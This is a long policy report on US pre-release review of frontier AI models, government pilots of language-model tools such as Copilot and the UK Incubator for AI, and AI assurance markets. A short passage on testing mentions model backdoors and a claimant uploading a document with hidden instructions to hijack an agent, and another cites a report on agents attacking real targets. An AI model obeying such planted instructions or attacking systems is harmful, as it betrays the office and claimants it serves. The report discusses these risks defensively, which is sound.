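OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, wanted OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

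The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own test results did not seem to require a limited release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that the strongest version had found bugs in two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack, so it fell below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber ability. The government had not published a threshold.

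OpenAI gave differing accounts of how much the government decided. Its announcement said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described the process as sending names and getting feedback. But in a memo to staff that Quartz (2026) quoted, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was approving access "customer by customer".

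OpenAI accepted this process as the quickest way to a wider launch, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration had reportedly approved the launch by 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

Later in July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said officials were choosing which organisations would get the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

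### A framework that stayed secret

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can volunteer closed models for review on agreed security terms, and the framework does not restrict open models after release. Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, have no reason to volunteer.

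The text was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the text covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The second point had consequences in September, when British testers faced losing access to new American models, as Kelly reported.

The White House also went back to asking companies for promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with four commitments, including independent audits and stronger internal controls (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Meta's signature was a gain because it had not been among the five developers with testing agreements in May. Microsoft was one of those five but did not sign the accord.

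Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that America would stick with self-regulation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, largely welcomed that but thought the accord left other questions about governing frontier AI open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it more drily, as an arrangement in which the companies were to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Such an accord does not limit the export powers that the government used in June.

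### A security check or a licence?

Before the export controls came in, CSIS published the main case for seeing the order as a light check. It argued that access was voluntary and five large developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the order would probably change little beyond extending this practice to more agencies.

That forecast was wrong within days, but the idea behind the check is still reasonable. Jordan Rae Kelly, a White House cyber official in Trump's first term, told CyberScoop that the administration's position had merit, because attackers can now exploit a flaw within minutes of its discovery, though she also thought the position had not been clear. Both holds were shorter than the 30 days in the order.

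A hold on release gains little time, because open models with similar skills are only months behind. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy under President Obama, pointed out in the same article that nobody is gaining five or ten years. A month's head start helps almost no one except a bank that uses it to fix its software.

Others think the United States now effectively licenses AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes this case most fully. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that once the government had forced one company's models offline, the next company could hardly refuse its request. It gives the hypothetical example of a president secretly giving one party's national committee early access to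 a new model before an election and denying it to the other's. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions, but with disclosure and access to the courts.

This complaint extends beyond Trump's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argues that the order created an involuntary approval system from the start, and cites June's events as proof. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, came to the same view when the limits were extended to OpenAI, because Anthropic was then no longer a special case.

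The administration can point to section 3(c) of the order, under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause only stops officials from using that section as authority for a licence. It does not forbid them to require one under another law, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have. The export controls therefore do not contradict the clause's wording, though the Center for American Progress calls them a stark contradiction of it. Developers who read 3(c) as a promise that they would not need a licence were mistaken.

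*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises the disclaimer for the opposite reason. It argues that a proper mandatory system would need a government benchmark able to show when a model has become dangerous, and that the order then declined to build such a system.

The scheme looked most like licensing in June and July, when for a few weeks two companies could not sell their best models freely until officials agreed. It is hard to tell whether that description still fits, because the rules have been secret since August. The third view of the scheme centres on this secrecy, and critics have turned it into a practical test.

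### Five questions for any review

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, then asks what a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could find out about the US government's review.

1. **What makes a model covered?** The threshold is secret. De Mooy would keep the tests classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, much as export rules have long published the strength of encryption they cover. Some laws use the computing power spent on training instead, such as the EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations. Developers can predict that in advance, but later training can make a model more dangerous without crossing the line.
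2. **How long can the review last?** Up to 30 days, but the order does not settle when the clock starts, who can extend it or what happens when it runs out. De Mooy wants release to be the default at the end, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.
3. **Who gets early access?** Roughly 100 organisations had it by August, and nobody had published the criteria.
4. **How can a developer appeal?** The order offers no route, and section 5(c) rules out using it to claim any right in court. De Mooy proposes written reasons and an appeal to another part of government.
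5. **What will the public learn?** The order requires no public account. She asks at least for yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

Of the five proposals, releasing a model by default when the testing deadline passes is the most contestable. It would make testers finish on time, but a developer could answer their questions slowly until time ran out. Pausing the clock whenever the developer owes an answer would prevent most of this. The other four proposals would cost the government very little, and a foreign spy would learn almost nothing new from a published list of broad categories of danger.

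### A serious finding on day 20

Suppose a developer gives a new model to American and British testers and plans to release it to its first partners after 30 days. On day 20 the testers find that it can break into hospital networks by combining two unknown flaws in common software. The developer needs seven days to build a safeguard, and the testers need five to check it, so they will finish on day 32, two days after the planned release.

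In the United States, the NSA could designate the model as covered, if it had not already, and officials could start getting the software flaws fixed through the order's cybersecurity clearinghouse. They would probably ask the developer to wait, or to begin with a smaller group, as they did with GPT-5.6. If the developer refused, the order would not let them hold the model back, but the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June. The published rules do not cover whether the clock stops while the developer works on a fix, how much of the evidence the developer may see, or who settles a disagreement between the NSA and CAISSI. The framework may cover all of this, but it is secret, so a hospital waiting for the model would not know.

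In Britain, the institute would send its findings to the developer and brief ministers, and the National Cyber Security Centre could help hospitals prepare. The company would then decide whether to release the model. No minister could order even a two-day delay, and there is no procedure to follow if the company thinks the testers are wrong.

The European Commission has more formal power but would find it harder to use in time. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined, but can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. These powers have similar limits to the Commission's power to demand access, and the Act has no emergency timetable for a model due out in ten days.

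The developer would very likely accept a two-day delay in all three places, since an attack on a hospital would harm it far more than waiting. If the safeguard took six months to build, the differences between the governments' powers would matter much more. The Commission would have time to complete its procedure. American officials could press the developer to keep the model among its trusted partners, since the order sets no time limit on that stage, or they could use export controls again. British ministers could still only try to persuade the developer to wait.

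## Using language models inside government

Civil servants mostly use language models for routine paperwork. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave up to 1,000 staff a Microsoft assistant in late 2024. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found that they used it most often to summarise meetings, write emails and condense messages. Doing such work faster saves a few minutes at a time, and mistakes in it rarely attract public attention. A government has to decide whether thousands of these small savings, after accounting for errors, are worth the price. Other units have been working on that question since November 2023, when ministers took responsibility for adoption away from Britain's testers.

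### From an idea to a working service

Suppose a council's housing officers spend hours writing up visits to tenants, and someone suggests a model that turns recordings into notes. The council could proceed in six steps.

1. Choose a task. The International Growth Centre's *IGC AI Playbook for Government* advises teams to start with a problem they face every day. The International Growth Centre, an economic research organisation, prefers problems of medium to high impact and lower complexity. Writing up visits qualifies, while reducing homelessness is far too broad.
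2. Set a baseline. For a month before anyone gets the tool, the council records how long the notes take, how many contain mistakes and how soon tenants hear back.
3. Run a limited pilot. A lottery decides which officers get the tool first, and the others serve as the comparison. The council sets an end date and writes down in advance what would justify carrying on, such as a quarter less time with no rise in serious errors.
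4. Check errors and data protection. Someone compares a sample of notes with the recordings and counts omissions as well as inventions. The council also settles its legal basis for recording tenants, how long it keeps the files, and whether the supplier may train models on them.
5. Buy or build. General office assistants are already on sale, so building one seldom makes sense. A government may have to build when a task is peculiar to it, such as reading decades-old handwritten planning records.
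6. Scale or stop. If the pilot meets its targets, the council budgets for licences, training and support. If it does not, the council switches the tool off and publishes the reason, so that the next council doesn't repeat the experiment.

The checks in step 4 can reveal old problems with file permissions. Microsoft's assistant can retrieve any file its user has permission to open, including files the user was never meant to see. A department that finds such problems should fix them before the pilot.

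A pilot with no targets is hard to stop because nobody can tell whether it has succeeded or failed. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Michael Lynch, deputy administrator of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, told a conference in June that "pilots just kind of go nowhere".

### What the centre should do

In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, describes agencies running separate pilots and "solving the same problems over and over". He wants GSA to do the "boring" work of buying, testing and security approval once for all agencies, so that each can start straight away.

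A guide on one of GSA's websites warns against a central group of specialists who do AI work for other offices on request. It recommends that the people responsible for a service decide where to use AI, since they can best judge its value.

The two positions are compatible if the centre supplies what every service needs and leaves judgements about the work to the people who do it.

| Step | Central team | Department or council running the service |
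|---|---|---|
| Choose a task | Notices when several bodies have the same problem | Decides which problem matters most |
| Set a baseline | Suggests common measures | Collects the figures |
| Run a pilot | Provides a secure tool and help with the design | Provides staff time and real cases |
| Check errors and data | Reviews the supplier's security once for everybody | Checks outputs against its own rules, and answers for personal data |
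| Buy or build | Negotiates prices and builds shared tools | States what the tool must do, and pays to run it |
| Scale or stop | Publishes results, including failures | Makes the decision and defends it |

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) divides its projects in a similar way. *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (GDS, 2025) describes some projects that a department owns with expert help from the centre, some that GDS builds once for many users, and some that come from industry. The education ministry, for example, owns a store of content for teachers' AI tools.

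A central team also has to choose between employing engineers and hiring consultants. Wani (2026), in *How to build an AI team in government*, estimates that an engineer with a salary of £105,000 to £115,000 costs £163,000 to £178,000 a year including pension and overheads. A consultant from a large firm costs £198,000 to £308,000 for 220 days. At the midpoints of those ranges, the employee is cheaper if there are more than about 148 days of work a year. A department with a single three-month project should probably hire the consultant, though it will lose the consultant's knowledge when the project ends.

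### Britain's Incubator for AI

The British government set up the Incubator for AI in November 2023. By late 2025 it was part of the Government Digital Service, according to the California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is building AI for the public good* (2026). The Incubator now has more than 60 staff, who build tools and test them with the departments and councils that might use them.

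Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital map data, has spread furthest. The Incubator studied it with over 30 planning authorities, then offered it to every planning authority in England in May 2026. By September more than 120 councils were using it, according to the Incubator for AI's *Building a Better Britain with AI*. The task suits a model because there is a lot of it, officials dislike it, and they can check the result against the original map.

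Minute transcribes meetings and drafts the notes. About 400 people in 22 councils tried it, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. Ministers said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* that it cut the time needed to write up a one-hour meeting by an hour. The housing ministry is now building its own service on Minute, called Local Transcribe, which also drafts case notes for officers to edit, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. This is a good way for a central team to hand over a product, because the Incubator keeps its engineers free for new work and the ministry gets a tool designed around housing cases.

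Consult sorts replies to public consultations into themes. The Incubator credits it with saving 200,000 hours of manual review. That figure depends on how long officials would otherwise have spent, and they might have read only a sample of the replies to a very large consultation. In testing, an official took a median of 23 seconds to review the themes Consult had assigned to a response. That speed is useful, but an official working so quickly might miss an unusual argument. The Incubator discourages using ThemeFinder, its published software for the same kind of analysis, for critical purposes.

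The Incubator for AI also makes tools for officials who work with law and Parliament. Lex searches 1.5 million sections of legislation and 63,000 court cases, and the Incubator has opened it to the public. Parlex analyses debates and parliamentary questions.

Most of the published evidence on these tools comes from the team that built them. Wani's favourable account has a similar limitation, because it summarises a playbook he wrote with Liam Wilkinson, the Incubator's head of AI incubation, and others. But Wani is open about the obstacles. He says poor data may be the largest barrier to wider use, because NHS records are fragmented and most historical council records are on paper, which even a better model could not read until they were digitised.

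### USAi, the American shared platform

The US General Services Administration (GSA) launched USAi in August 2025 as a free platform where federal employees could try models from several companies. GSA manages the platform, which offers chat, code generation and document summaries. Agencies can compare models there before buying one, without spending months on their own security approvals. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned a large expansion by the end of the year.

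In September GSA began charging each agency a platform fee for USAi plus the cost of its usage, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. Charging should produce better evidence of the platform's value, because an agency that pays to renew must value it more than one that accepted it for free. But it could also drive away small agencies that cannot easily predict their usage.

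Several of GSA's discounted deals with AI companies were due to expire that same month, with no public plan for replacing all of them. An agency that had tested a model at an introductory price then had to find out whether it could afford the full price. GSA has since agreed a 50% discount on pay-per-use access to OpenAI's models, with no minimum order.

### Australia and France

Australia tried Microsoft 365 Copilot across its government in the first half of 2024, with more than 7,600 staff in over 60 agencies. The government's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* includes the supporting data tables, so other governments can check its conclusions. Only about a third of the participants surveyed used the assistant every day. Australia has since developed GovAI, a shared service that its finance department runs, and in November 2025 it published a plan to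 give every federal public servant access to generative AI.

France has an incubator called ALLiaNCE within DINUM, the state's digital directorate. According to the OECD, France set it up because ministries were facing the same obstacles separately, which duplicated effort and left security uneven. ALLiaNCE helps project teams build tools and test them with real users.

### Task Force Lima

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defence, set up Task Force Lima, a temporary body under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, to find out where the armed forces could use generative AI safely. That November she said the Pentagon had found more than 180 instances where such tools could help.

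The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024. Its replacement, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, had about $100 million to run pilots in fields from logistics to health records. A year later the department opened GenAI.mil, a shared platform that first offered staff Google's Gemini. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that the department made agreements with eight suppliers in 2026 for use on classified systems, and predicts that having several suppliers will prevent dependence on any one of them.

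A deadline suited Task Force Lima because it was surveying possible uses, a job that can be finished. A service that staff rely on every day needs someone to pay for it, update it and answer complaints for as long as it runs. The Pentagon took 28 months to get from the survey to a general platform, with a second temporary unit in between. A government starting now could go faster by naming the service's permanent owner before the taskforce begins.

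### Twenty-six minutes a day

In Britain's largest trial, 20,000 staff in 12 organisations were given Copilot from September to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. The Department for Business and Trade, which took part, found no evidence in its own evaluation that time savings had improved productivity.

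Near the end of the trial, GDS asked users to estimate their average daily time saving by choosing a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. It used the midpoint of each range, except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes, and averaged the 7,115 replies. The trial had no comparison group, and GDS could not tell how people spent the time they saved.

Respondents used Copilot more than other licence holders did. Only 2% of respondents had not used it at all, whereas about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the inactive staff saved no time and the other non-respondents saved as much as respondents did, the average saving falls to about 21 minutes per licence.

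Staff at the business department kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as lost if the user had thrown away the output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. For image generation, for example, this turned an apparent saving of 1.5 hours per task into a loss of half an hour.

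Multiplying the adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of such tasks gives a total of roughly 610 hours for the 300 diaries analysed. That is about two hours a week per diary, or 24 minutes a day, so the two studies' estimates of *reported* time savings are nearly the same. Without the adjustments, the department's figure would have been more than twice as high.

The department went further and asked whether anything had changed as a result. Six colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement in the work of those who had them. Some users spent the time they saved on training or a lunchtime walk, which may benefit them but will not show up in the department's output. The evaluators pointed out that productivity had not been a key aim and that they had collected little data on it. Their result is therefore weak evidence that Copilot failed to raise productivity, and mainly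 shows that saving time does not prove a gain in productivity.

The evaluators also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with, out of 5 | Accuracy without, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
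| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The sample was so small that one slow typist could change the result in a row of the table. Even so, the table suggests which kinds of task to test properly. Copilot did well at summaries, but the slides it produced quickly were inaccurate. Users who kept diaries thought it had saved them time on data analysis, but the users whom evaluators observed were slower with it.

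More recent British tests have also mostly asked users how much time they saved. Among 269 users of Redbox, an Incubator tool for secure access to LLMs, the median reported saving was two hours a week on the task they used it for most, which is again 24 minutes a day. The three surveys' agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they share a method and could share its errors. The models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so a department should treat these figures as a reason to run its own trial.

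### Why minutes saved differ from work done

To report how much time an AI tool saved them, people have to guess how long the task would have taken without it, and they guess badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit evaluator, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but users may be no better at judging their own speed.

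Saving time on one task may not make the whole service faster. If a caseworker uses a language model to draft decisions twice as fast but a manager still approves only 30 a day, claimants wait just as long. Saving one person time may also create more work for others, as when a quickly written report is longer and takes ten colleagues more time to read.

A department can avoid most of this by measuring the service itself. A benefits office could track how many correct decisions each team makes per week, how many days claimants wait, and what share of decisions are overturned on appeal. If the office chose by lottery which teams got the tool first, a difference between the groups would be good evidence of the tool's effect. The business department gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, but it did not compare their output with that of similar staff who did not get one.

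### A break-even calculation

The yearly value of a licence is the number of working days, times the useful minutes gained per day, times the cost of a minute of staff time. Useful minutes are the minutes saved, minus any extra time spent checking, times the share of the remaining time that goes into useful work.

An employee paid about £38,000 a year costs roughly £30 an hour, including employer's pension contributions at the 28.97% rate that Wani uses. Over 220 working days, one useful minute gained each day is worth £110 a year. If the licence costs £300 a year and training and support cost another £150, the department breaks even at just over four useful minutes a day.

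| | Face value | Middle case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per day | 26 | 21 | 10 |
| Extra checking, in minutes | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Share put to useful work | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Useful minutes per day | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Value per year | £2,860 | £880 | £330 |
| Cost per year | £450 | £450 | £450 |
| Net result per licence | +£2,410 | +£430 | −£120 |

The first column uses the trial's average as it stands, and the second starts from the estimate of 21 minutes per licence. The checking times, the shares and the cautious ten minutes are assumptions that a department can replace with its own figures after a pilot.

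The low threshold explains why so many governments buy these tools on little evidence. But errors can quickly erase the gain. In the middle case, seven extra errors a year per user, each taking two hours to fix, would cost £420 and leave a net gain of £10. The licence is also paid for in cash, while the benefit is mostly staff time. If a finance ministry cut the department's budget by £880 per user, it would be removing money the department had not saved, unless the department could also manage with fewer staff or less overtime.

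Giving every employee a licence reduces value for money because some licences go unused. In the business department, about 36% of licence holders did not use Copilot in an average week. Paying by use, as American agencies now can, removes the cost of idle licences but makes the bill harder to predict, especially if staff start running agents for hours.

### Putting tests into the purchase

In March 2026 CAISI, the American testing centre, signed an agreement with GSA to support evaluation for USAi. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the two will produce guidelines for assessing AI systems before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards. According to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*, CAISI will help choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

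The agreement is a sensible way to share scarce testers. An agency that buys a few hundred licences cannot make a developer answer questions, but the General Services Administration (GSA) has more bargaining power because it buys for the whole government. The agreement also keeps testing separate from buying.

Testing a model before purchase has limited value if the supplier can change it the following month. GSA partly addressed this problem with a standard contract clause that took effect on 19 October. The clause lets the government run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes bias materially worse, weakens safeguards or degrades performance.

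The seven-day notice period weakens the clause, because an office that sends 10,000 letters a month could send about 2,300 in those seven days. The contractor is also the first to judge whether a change was material. Agencies should therefore rerun their own tests whenever the version changes, and ask for contracts that let them stay on the old version until those tests are finished.

### What a benefits office or hospital still has to test

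National security tests of language models can also be useful to local services. If testers find a backdoor in a model, hospitals should not connect it to patient records. Tests of how easily outsiders can hijack an agent are relevant to a benefits office, because a claimant could upload a document with hidden instructions for the model that reads it. But a model could pass all of these tests and still make mistakes about housing rules.

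A benefits office can start by testing a model on 300 closed cases whose correct outcomes experienced caseworkers have confirmed, including some that went to appeal. If the model gets all 300 right, the office can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 1%. If only 30 of the cases involved an interpreter, a perfect score on those 30 shows only, with the same confidence, that the error rate for such cases is below about 10%. The office should include more cases from any group for which the model might be less accurate, and repeat the test when the benefit rules change.

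In a hospital, a language model can do more harm by leaving out a fact than by inventing one. A discharge summary may read perfectly but omit the patient's penicillin allergy. Testers should count such errors separately from clumsy phrasing, because an average quality score would make them hard to see.

The hospital also has to test how well its staff check the model's work. In one of the British projects, clinicians keep final control over what the model writes, according to the UK government's *AI Exemplars programme*. This control protects patients only if the clinicians notice mistakes. In an exercise with no real patients, the hospital could plant 20 serious errors among 200 summaries and count how many the clinicians find. If they find 15, they miss a quarter. At that rate, if the model makes a serious error in 2% of summaries, one patient in 200 would go home with a serious error in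 their notes.

Few hospitals or benefits offices can design all this testing alone, though they could pay a private assurance firm to help. A central team can provide the testing software and a template plan, while people who know the work write the questions and mark the answers. The Incubator already works this way in education, where 146 teachers are building the benchmarks for AI tutors.

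## Supporting safe adoption across the economy

Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees. If one in ten used a language model for something worth checking, and each check took one tester one week, the AI Security Institute's hundred or so technical staff would need about 30 years to do the checks. They would have no time to test frontier models, and most of the products would have changed long before they were checked.

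A state can influence how businesses use models without inspecting each one. It can publish guidance, help write standards, build a market of private firms that test AI products, and rely on the regulators that already supervise hospitals and banks. It can also provide computing power, invest in companies and share information about security flaws.

### Guidance, buyers and regulators

Guidance is the least expensive way for governments to support safe adoption. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, British ministers planned a free self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies, and later wanted to build it into government purchasing. Any number of firms can use a questionnaire, but each firm assesses its own answers. Firms would take it more seriously if they could lose a government contract for giving a false answer.

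Private customers can apply similar pressure. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the trade association techUK, reports that investors now ask for evidence of independent checks and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. Some of techUK's members sell such checks, so it has an interest in the trend.

Sector regulators have legal powers that the institute lacks, and they can recognise harm in their own field. New York's financial regulator, for example, has advised the firms it supervises to review whether they need to find and fix software flaws faster because of frontier models. The law firm Wiley Rein describes the advice in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The regulator didn't need an AI law to give this advice, because the firms already have to assess their security risks.

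But a bank regulator supervises banks, and usually doesn't supervise the company that developed the model behind a bank's chatbot. Few sector regulators could examine a frontier model even if a developer let them. They need someone else to test the model, and someone to test the products companies build on it.

### Assurance firms

Thousands of products may use the same frontier model, so it makes sense for the state to test the model once and for private firms to test the products. The institute would look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, while an assurance firm would check whether a recruitment product treats applicants fairly, or whether an accounting product calculates tax correctly. An accreditation body would check that the assurance firms were competent and impartial. In Britain that would be UKAS, the national accreditation service.

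The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published in September, sets out plans for the country's AI assurance market. It values the market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with more than 524 companies and about 12,500 jobs. Independent firms that check other companies' systems make up only a small part of the market.

The government forecast that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the barriers to wider use of AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give nearly the same figure for 2030, which would require growth of more than 60% a year. They also cite a global projection of as much as $276 billion by 2030. Most of the industry's potential customers have no legal duty to use its services, and the ministry that published the government's forecast wanted to attract investment.

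The same ministry found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills. It also cited research suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. Assurance firms told officials that they struggled to recruit people with the right mix of technical and legal knowledge, and that clients were reluctant to share training data or documents.

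Ministers considered certifying assurers (the people who check AI systems), certifying their methods or accrediting their firms, and decided to start with the people. A consortium began work in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads on qualifications, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on innovation and measurement. The government wanted the consortium to produce a code of ethics, a list of the skills assurers need, and a description of the information clients should expect to hand over, all in its first year.

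The government also promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of checking highly capable systems. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, reported that ministers had invested £10.5 million in a centre at NPL and described it as a central pillar of the fund. If the centre's money comes out of the £11 million, only £500,000 remains for everyone else. Even the full £11 million is about 1% of what the government thought the AI assurance market was worth in 2024.

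Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS to certify the firms that meet them. Certification would give government buyers a list of trusted suppliers and give the firms a mark of quality to show private customers. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, could become the industry's standard tool, which would make it cheaper to start new firms.

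This would give the institute useful work that doesn't depend on early access to models. But its remit covers only security risks, so while it could reasonably write the requirements for resisting hackers, another body would have to write those for fair recruitment.

### What a certificate can promise

The tests behind a certificate can show only that one version of a product did well on certain tasks, and nobody has yet settled which tasks matter most. A buyer who sees the certificate will probably still conclude that the product is safe.

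The UK government raised part of this objection. It warned that certifying assurance methods now could give the impression that experts agree when they don't, and could make it harder for firms to update their methods. It also noted that certification under a long-established scheme for IT product security took six months to a year on average. If a developer replaced its models every 59 days, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, it would release about three new versions during a six-month certification.

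The argument for certifying AI products is that hospitals and banks are buying them anyway, and without an independent check they have to rely on what the seller tells them. A certificate can also state its limits by naming the version, the tests, the error rate and an expiry date. Certifying auditors provides even less assurance about products, because it shows only that the auditors know the subject. The government left the certification of AI products out of its plan.

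That reply is convincing only if certificates stay narrow. Sellers will want to reduce them to a badge on a website, and busy buyers will gladly accept it. The consortium could require any such badge to show the version and expiry date.

### The Sovereign AI Unit

The Sovereign AI Unit took on much of the work of building national capability that DSIT had kept in 2023. According to its recruitment notice, *Managing Partner*, the unit has up to £500 million to increase growth and strengthen national security using British AI.

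In April 2026 the unit launched a venture capital fund inside government. It takes stakes of £1 million to £10 million in British AI companies, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). The companies also get free access to the country's most powerful AI supercomputers and faster visas for staff. Ministers argued that too many British firms fail to turn good research into large businesses, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*.

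If the unit spent all its money on the largest stakes, it could back 50 companies. British AI start-ups raised £6 billion from private investors in the year before the launch, so the whole fund equals about one month of that investment. Many founders may therefore value the supercomputers more than the cash. A £10 million stake would not pay for a frontier model, so the fund looks better suited to companies that build on other people's models or make specialised ones.

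Unlike a grant, owning shares gives taxpayers a return when a company succeeds. City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’* cites the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank that wanted ministers to go further and redistribute the returns from public investment in AI.

The unit also arranged the February 2025 agreement with the American developer Anthropic, which covered scientific uses of AI as well as public services. The UK government said at the time that it wanted more agreements with leading AI companies, and it signed a memorandum with OpenAI that July. British firms and public services need capable models now, and the best ones are American, so even a unit with "sovereign" in its name has reason to work with American companies.

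### Investor, host and tester

Until July 2026, DSIT invested in British AI firms, courted American developers and oversaw the institute that tested those developers' models.

The investments could make developers less willing to cooperate with the institute. OpenAI might hesitate to show an unreleased model to testers whose ministry owned part of a competitor, even if the testers never spoke to the investment team. Courting foreign companies creates a different problem, because a minister about to announce a company's new British office will not want a critical test report of its models to come out that week.

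The fund has its own conflict of interest. UKTN's *UK government launches £500m Sovereign AI unit* (2026) lists help to "navigate and shape regulatory innovation" among the benefits the fund offers companies. A state that owns part of a company and also helps it influence the rules will struggle to convince rivals that those rules are neutral.

There are arguments for keeping the jobs together. A single minister can weigh growth against security, and a developer may take testing more seriously from a government that it also hopes to do business with. The institute has also published awkward findings about its government's partners. Its August 2026 report on agents that attacked real targets, for example, named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is some evidence that ministers are not suppressing bad news, although outsiders would struggle to detect it if they were.

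The break-up of DSIT did not fully separate these jobs, because Narayan, the AI minister, still covers both the institute's new department and the business department. Ministers could reduce the remaining conflict by publishing every stake the fund takes, keeping unreleased test results away from investment staff, and letting the institute publish without approval from anyone who negotiates with the companies.

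### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

The United States has approached adoption through security. In its June 2026 order, the White House told the Treasury to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. It also told the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". These organisations are likely to use AI more readily if they can defend the systems they connect it to.

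The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. It works roughly as follows.

1. Companies and public bodies send in flaws that AI models have found, through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped to build.
2. The clearinghouse removes duplicates and checks that each flaw is real.
3. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes.
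4. The clearinghouse informs the software's makers through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform, and helps to get the fixes to organisations that use the software.

Removing duplicate reports is useful because, if 20 companies use the same model to check the same piece of free software, the volunteer who maintains it could receive 20 reports of one flaw.

At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but the announcement didn't say how many the clearinghouse had received or fixed. CISA and the Treasury released a reporting tool in August, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). The experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the scheme could help organisations decide what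 to fix first. The best measure of success would be how long it takes hospitals and utilities to install a fix after a flaw is reported.

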